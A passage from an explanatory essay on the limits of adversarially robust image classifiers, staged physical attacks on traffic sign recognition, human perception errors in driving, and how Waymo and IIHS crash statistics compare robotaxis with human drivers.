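| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3.1% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.2% | 67.5% | 62.8% |

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that certified training has little left to gain. The best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists nothing higher than 62.7% at the same radius.

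But the CIFAR-10 limit is probably too low. The formula doesn't depend on how anyone proves robustness, so the limit should also apply to uncertified networks. Yet *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 networks trained to resist attacks, and the best one withstood a standard set of strong attacks on 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. An image that is safe from every change of up to 8 levels is also safe from every change of up to 2. So either those attacks missed a successful change of 2 levels or less on about 780 of the 10,000 test images, or the true limit is above 67.5%. The second seems more likely, because each image has 3,072 color values and Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of images from a limited sample. Their argument that a limit exists is sound, but its value for real photographs remains uncertain.

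The limit also depends on how strict the requirement is. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) covers a looser requirement, under which the classifier may give a different answer in a small share of each neighborhood. The limit rises as that share grows. If the brightness classifier may fail in 10% of each neighborhood, only objects between 0.46 and 0.54 still break the rule, and the limit rises from 90% to 92%. The looser requirement is sensible for random disturbances, which will seldom land in the tolerated 10%, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker, who will search for that part.

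### What scale has achieved

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted the first detailed scaling laws for networks trained on attacked images. Larger models, more data and more realistic synthetic images all improved accuracy under attack. The researchers used these laws to decide how to divide their computation, and raised the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from about 71% to 73.71%. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

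Their curves also flatten at about 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would require about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

To find out why the curves flatten, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their network. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the network scored 79.49% and the people 96.46%. Three colleagues are a very small sample. The attacks also targeted the network, so people might do worse on images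 designed to fool humans.

Progress since then has been slow. The 75.28% in Bunzel's review is only 1.6 percentage points higher, and that network also dates from 2024. On ImageNet's larger photographs, the networks in the review averaged 46.69% at half the radius (4/255). *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that larger models generally resist attacks better on ImageNet, but that larger language models are not consistently more resistant.

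Scale has been less useful for guarantees. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended certified training to models with billions of parameters and improved on most earlier results. But on small image sets, making the model even larger raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered its certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to too little data. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the 2025 comparison is 35.3%, less than half the best accuracy measured under attack.

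Making a network more robust also makes it less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's review mislabels 6.4% of these images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust networks at this radius are still, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. A carmaker that expects few attacks could therefore make its cars less safe overall by choosing the more robust network.

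### Tests on complete driving systems

A car's detector checks a sign in many frames, so fooling it in most of them may not be enough. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks meant to hide stop signs. They filmed altered signs on a real road, measured how often four detectors missed them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time on average. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the car always registered the sign in time to brake. The researchers then designed an attack against the whole system, which raised the violation rate by around 70%.

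The simulation may have understated the danger of the older attacks, because it dropped detections at random, whereas real misses tend to persist from frame to frame. With a 71% chance of a miss per frame, the car misses the sign in 16 consecutive frames 0.4% of the time if misses are independent, but 71% of the time if all 16 frames succeed or fail together.

Tests on production cars avoid this problem. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four popular 2023 and 2024 models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, and two hid a stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a rooftop parking lot and tried each combination three times. Three failures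 in three tries are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%, so the combined results are better evidence than the result for any one combination.

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they drove past its position. This makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to plant a false one. If a car makes ten independent checks for a sign, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability each time has only a 35% chance of hiding it in all ten. An attack that creates a false sign with 10% probability each time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

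*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate in making production vehicles display a sign that was not there, such as a 5 km/h speed limit. The signs appeared on the dashboard or central screen, so the result doesn't show that a car would have braked.

These were all staged tests. Investigators did not attribute the Williston, Delray Beach or Tempe crashes to a deliberately altered scene. Zhang and Sun write that adversarial examples can cause accidents, but they cite a research paper for this, not a crash investigation. Investigators could miss an attack, since they may have no usable camera images, as at Williston, or may overlook a small sticker.

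### A shortfall or a limit

In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the network failed on 26.3% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. About 7.3 percentage points of this came from invalid images, which no longer fit the label the test required. In the other 19 points, the object was usually still recognizable, so a better network could get most of those images right. However, the study's fitted curves suggest that achieving this by scaling up current methods would be prohibitively expensive.

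For a car, the balance between fixable and unavoidable errors depends on what it has to tell apart. A change of 8 levels cannot turn a clear, nearby stop sign into a speed limit sign, so the theoretical limit for that task is probably close to 100%, and the car that missed altered stop signs had a fixable weakness. But if the sky is at level 200 and the pale trailer is at 196, an attacker allowed 8 levels can erase the trailer completely. No camera software can guarantee that it will detect the trailer after such a change, but a radar could still pick it up, because changing the camera image does not change the radar echo.

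Unlike fog and floodwater, attackers also adapt to repairs. Brau and colleagues report that researchers often propose a defense and show that it stops known attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken it. A proof can rule out successful attacks that use the changes it covers, but an attacker may choose a different kind of change.

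## How machine errors compare with human errors

People make perception errors too. A driver waiting to pull out of a side street can look straight at an approaching motorcycle, fail to notice it and go. In *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles* (2018), Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern showed 56 adults photographs of road scenes from a driver's viewpoint and asked whether each was safe. The last photograph contained an unexpected extra vehicle. When it was a taxi, 31% failed to notice it, compared with 65% when it was a motorcycle.

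Even trained experts can miss things they look directly at. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

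The radiologists missed the gorilla although their eyes had collected plenty of information. People examine in detail only part of what they look at, and their expectations affect which part. A neural network applies the same calculation to the whole image, so it doesn't overlook things in quite this way. But a program trained only to find nodules would not report a gorilla either. Similarly, the Williston car's camera processor had learned to recognize vehicles from behind but not from the side.

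People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In signal detection theory, the rarity of the targets had raised the searchers' threshold for reporting one.

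This matters for anyone supervising a driver assistance system, because errors become rarer as the software improves. Suppose supervisors missed software errors at the same rates as these searchers missed tools. If the software went from making an error in half of scenes to making one in 1% of scenes, its errors would be 50 times rarer, but the errors supervisors missed would be only about 12 times rarer.

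### Dark trailers and reflective tape

The closest human parallel to the Williston crash is a driver who hits a trailer in the dark. *The Effectiveness of Retroreflective Tape on Heavy Trailers* (Morgan, 2001) describes a 1977 study of fatal crashes between cars and trucks with trailers in Michigan and Texas. Most happened in the dark, and the car often went under the trailer. Later research for NHTSA found that some drivers who hit a trailer from behind never saw the truck, some misjudged its distance or motion, and some judged both correctly but too late. Side impacts mostly happened while the truck was turning or was across the lanes, as at Williston.

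NHTSA responded by requiring heavy trailers built since December 1993 to have reflective material along their sides and rear. Manufacturers almost always use red-and-white tape, which reflects a car's headlights back toward the driver.

Morgan measured the effect using 10,959 crashes that state police in Florida and Pennsylvania investigated between 1997 and 1999, when some older trailers still had no tape. Tape can help prevent crashes in which another vehicle hits the side or rear of a trailer, so Morgan compared these with a control group of crashes that tape cannot help prevent, in which the truck ran off the road alone or hit something with its front. For example, if untaped trailers had 100 side or rear crashes for every 100 in the control group, and taped trailers had 71, the tape would have prevented 29% of side and rear crashes.

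| Conditions | Reduction in side and rear impacts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All dark conditions, including dawn and dusk | 29% | 19% to 39% |
| Dark roads without lighting | 41% | 31% to 51% |
| Lit roads at night, dawn and dusk | Not significant | |
| Daylight | Not significant | |

Adding tape to a trailer doesn't change the brakes, the road or the driver's eyesight, so comparing crashes into taped and untaped trailers comes close to measuring perception on its own. On unlit roads, about four in ten crashes into untaped trailers seem to have happened because the driver could not see the trailer well enough in time. The share caused by perception errors may be higher, because some drivers also miss trailers with tape.

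The estimates are less certain for smaller groups of crashes. In the dark, tape reduced rear impacts by 43% but side impacts, the kind that killed the two Tesla drivers, by only 17%. This difference did not appear consistently in both states. NHTSA's slides on the study give an overall reduction of 18% for Florida alone. Clean tape reduced rear impacts by 53% and dirty tape by 27%, so dirt can hinder human drivers as well as cameras.

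The tape is a partial exception to the optimists' point that people learn one at a time, because a single regulation made trailers easier to see for every driver. But the change took much longer than a software update. NHTSA adopted the rule in 1992, and owners had until June 2001 to put some form of reflective marking on older trailers. Morgan estimates that tape on all heavy trailers saves 191 to 350 lives a year. In the Delray Beach crash, neither the driver nor the software braked, even though the trailer had the tape.

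### How reliable human drivers are

Despite these failures, human drivers rarely kill anyone. The essay *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) starts from a US rate of about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions, or ten of Karpathy's nines. The best models for reading handwritten digits were right about 99.9% of the time, or three nines. The essay concludes that machines had a very long way to go.

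The ten-nines figure is based on a guess of 100 decisions per mile. If each of the 600 checks per mile in the earlier false-alarm example counted as a decision, the same death rate would mean one failure in 60 billion decisions.

The comparison with digits also counts every misread digit as an error, but a driver's mistake only if somebody dies. ArthurB, a commenter on the essay, objected that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with another decision. Suppose a driver misperceives something important once every 100 miles. At one death per 100 million miles, only one in a million of those errors is fatal. In the other cases, the driver looks again, somebody else brakes, or a guardrail or airbag prevents a death. Such a driver would have two nines of reliability per mile in perception, but eight in avoiding deaths.

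Other readers gave some of the credit to the engineers who design roads and cars, and pointed out that people have arranged everyday tasks around human mistakes. A machine that makes different mistakes will get less help from those arrangements. But it can still look again, and it has the same guardrails, so its perception doesn't need to be 99.99999999% accurate per image either. The essay is right that 99.9% accuracy on a test set is almost no evidence that a car is safe enough to drive, and judging that requires a record on real roads.

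### Waymo's record and how it builds the human benchmark

Waymo publishes crash figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. It compares them with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault.

| Kind of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
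|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 55 fewer serious-injury crashes. That 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes implies that its cars had about three, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

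The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city. They also raise the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

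To compare robotaxis with human drivers, some researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so in this example, comparing its rate with human drivers' crashes per mile would make an equally safe robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

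Waymo's percentage reductions depend heavily on how often local human drivers crash. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 and 2.49.

### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers. To adjust for unreported human crashes, it removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding the missing human crashes. Robotaxi companies had to tell NHTSA about even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

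The researchers began with 977 incidents from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They kept the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and had a usable description. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes and counted every maybe as a yes, which makes the robotaxis look worse.

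Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, gives crash rates that are lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

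The San Francisco result may make Waymo look worse than it is. Its cars drove mostly in the city itself during those years, while the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland.

Both analyses use crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, so they are not fully independent. But they handle unreported crashes in opposite ways and still find a large difference, which reporting habits alone probably don't explain.

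### Objections to the comparison

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo controls which information it releases. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data. Outsiders can use this data to recalculate the crash rates, but to count perception errors they would also need the sensor recordings.

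Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, so they have no occupants who could be hurt. Koopman tells Zipper that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Empty cars therefore make the injury figures look better, but they cannot account for most of the difference. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and the IIHS figure of 68% includes crashes without injuries.

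Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include how much people help the cars remotely. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of the design and has passed an independent audit. This is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the whole service is safer than human drivers, but a poor one for judging the software's perception, because crash figures don't include errors that remote assistants correct.

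Liu also considers the comparison unfair because Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark partly corrects for this by excluding freeways and weighting by area. But in the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, so the two groups probably drove on somewhat different roads. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day.

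Liu, like Koopman, objects to combining miles from different software versions. For injury crashes, Waymo could restart its count after every major update. Over 20 million miles with a new version, the difference would be clear, with 75 injury crashes expected at the human benchmark rate and about 13 at Waymo's usual rate. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. Rebuilding a record of fatal crashes would take far longer.

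The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so it is easier to beat than the rate for sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says the rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The right comparison depends on the trip that a robotaxi replaces. If the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, the average understates the risk of that trip. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, the driver would probably have been sober, but Waymo knows of no suitable public data on taxi crashes.

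### Too few deaths to compare

None of the crashes in the IIHS study that involved automated cars was fatal. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This drops to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives the rule of three: after n miles without a fatal crash, the highest rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

r = 3/n

Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles was still consistent with a rate as high as one per 17 million miles. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million, so Waymo's true rate could have been more than two and a half times the human one. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

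Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, draws a less favorable conclusion from a later total. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had by then been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, although they were not directly responsible for either. That is one per 64 million miles, while American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death. But this compares vehicles in fatal crashes with deaths, a mismatch much like the one between vehicles and crashes that Waymo warns about. At the IIHS rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash per 45 million miles, the figure for human drivers over the same distance would be 2.8. Waymo's total is slightly higher than the first benchmark predicts and slightly lower than the second, but two crashes are too few for either difference to be meaningful.

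The longer record to June 2026 is still too short to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo counts only about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside any crash for which it could not get the police report. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

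How many miles would be enough depends on how much safer the cars are. If their true rate of fatal crashes is lower than the human rate, r, by a fraction δ, then the mileage that gives an even chance of showing this at the usual 95% level is roughly

miles needed = (1.96/δ)² / r

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles for an even chance of showing it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 270 million |
| 50% | 700 million |
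| 20% | 4.4 billion |

Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, which by this formula would be enough to show a reduction of about 30%. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract Schneier (2025) quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, put the distance needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what a company wants to demonstrate. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

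### How much of the record is about perception

A crash rate depends on planning, caution and other people's driving as well as perception. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, which describes a 2020 study of human crashes, estimates that automated cars would avoid only about a third of them just by perceiving more accurately and never becoming incapacitated. EV Design & Manufacturing reports from the same study that errors in planning and deciding, such as driving too fast, contributed to about 40% of the crashes. If these shares apply to Waymo's streets, perfect perception and constant alertness alone could not produce 82% fewer injury crashes. Much of the reduction would then have to come from more careful driving, or from remaining differences between the trips compared.

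Rear-end crashes are more informative about perception. A car that hits the vehicle ahead has usually detected it too late or responded badly, while a car hit from behind is more often hit because of someone else's error. Among two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues counted two in which a driverless Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. Human drivers would have had about 22 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 91% lower, with a 95% interval of 63% to 98%. This is the best public evidence that Waymo's cars seldom fail to detect a vehicle in front of them, although good planning also helps prevent these crashes.

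The same data also offer evidence about false alarms, because a car that often braked for nothing should get hit from behind more often. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 13 times, 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, though chance could explain that difference. So there is no sign that Waymo's cars avoid hitting other cars by braking so often that it becomes dangerous.

The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes, or about one per 5 million miles. That rate covers software errors of every kind, so perception errors were presumably the main cause of a police-reportable crash no more often than that. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many perception errors caused no harm.

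Comparing crashes in darkness and daylight might isolate perception better, since traffic rules don't change at sunset. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If Waymo's cars and human drivers did the same share of their driving in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be about 52% lower than the human rate in the dark and 74% lower in the light, which would suggest that its advantage shrinks at night. But robotaxis may well do more of their driving at night, and the study didn't have the mileage by lighting needed to check.

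A widely cited result about dawn and dusk has the same weakness. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. In most similar situations, the automated driving systems were less likely to crash. However, their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as those of human drivers at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times in turns.

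A low sun and fading light could plausibly confuse cameras, but the study compared crash reports with each other rather than with miles driven, so it didn't measure crash rates. Suppose automated cars had 80% fewer crashes per mile than people in ordinary light and the same number per mile at dusk. The ratio of dusk crashes to ordinary-light crashes would then be five times as high for automated cars as for people. That would give an odds ratio of 5, even though the cars were no more dangerous than people at dusk.

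Researchers could compare perception directly by showing people and software the same recorded scenes and counting the hazards each failed to report in time. Waymo makes a related comparison between its software and a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop, but that comparison measures collision avoidance, so it too combines perception with planning.

### Errors that no human would make

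Even if machines make fewer errors than people, they make some that are hard to imagine a person making. Zipper mentions robotaxis that drove into floodwater and one that drove through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. His worst example is from San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet to the curb, while a person would probably have stopped. Liu says a human driver would find nothing difficult in about 95% of the situations where automated vehicles crash or their automation disengages.

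People also make errors that would seem strange if a machine made them. Drivers fall asleep at 70 mph, or look straight at a motorcycle and pull out in front of it. Everyone is used to these mistakes, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the victims.

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and robotaxis would kill 20, including 15 through errors that no human would make. Someone who preferred the human drivers because of those errors would have to count each of the 15 deaths as more than six ordinary ones, which is hard to justify morally.

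Schneier says people treat deaths caused by computer drivers differently from those caused by human drivers, and he expects this to change as computer drivers become more familiar. He quotes a co-author of a forthcoming book who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial that had as many deaths as automated vehicle trials have had. One of Schneier's readers replied that researchers stop a drug trial when more people die with the treatment than without it, not as soon as anybody dies. The reader is right about drug trials, but that comparison requires enough deaths in both groups, and there have been too few robotaxi deaths so far to make it.

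Strange errors deserve extra attention because other people on the road are less able to compensate for them than for familiar mistakes. A cyclist may notice that a driver is looking at a phone and keep back, but has no way of knowing that a robotaxi has failed to recognize a flooded street. One strange error may also repeat across a fleet, because many cars run the same software.

A strange error is also evidence about what other errors a system may make. A driver who misjudges the depth of floodwater and enters it tells us little about how they would drive near a school bus. But software that enters water almost any adult would avoid may lack knowledge it also needs elsewhere, so its past crash rate may be a poor guide to its safety in new cities and weather. This evidence matters most while the system's driving record is short. After several billion miles in varied conditions, the death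 total would already include deaths from strange errors, and there would be less reason to give those errors extra weight.
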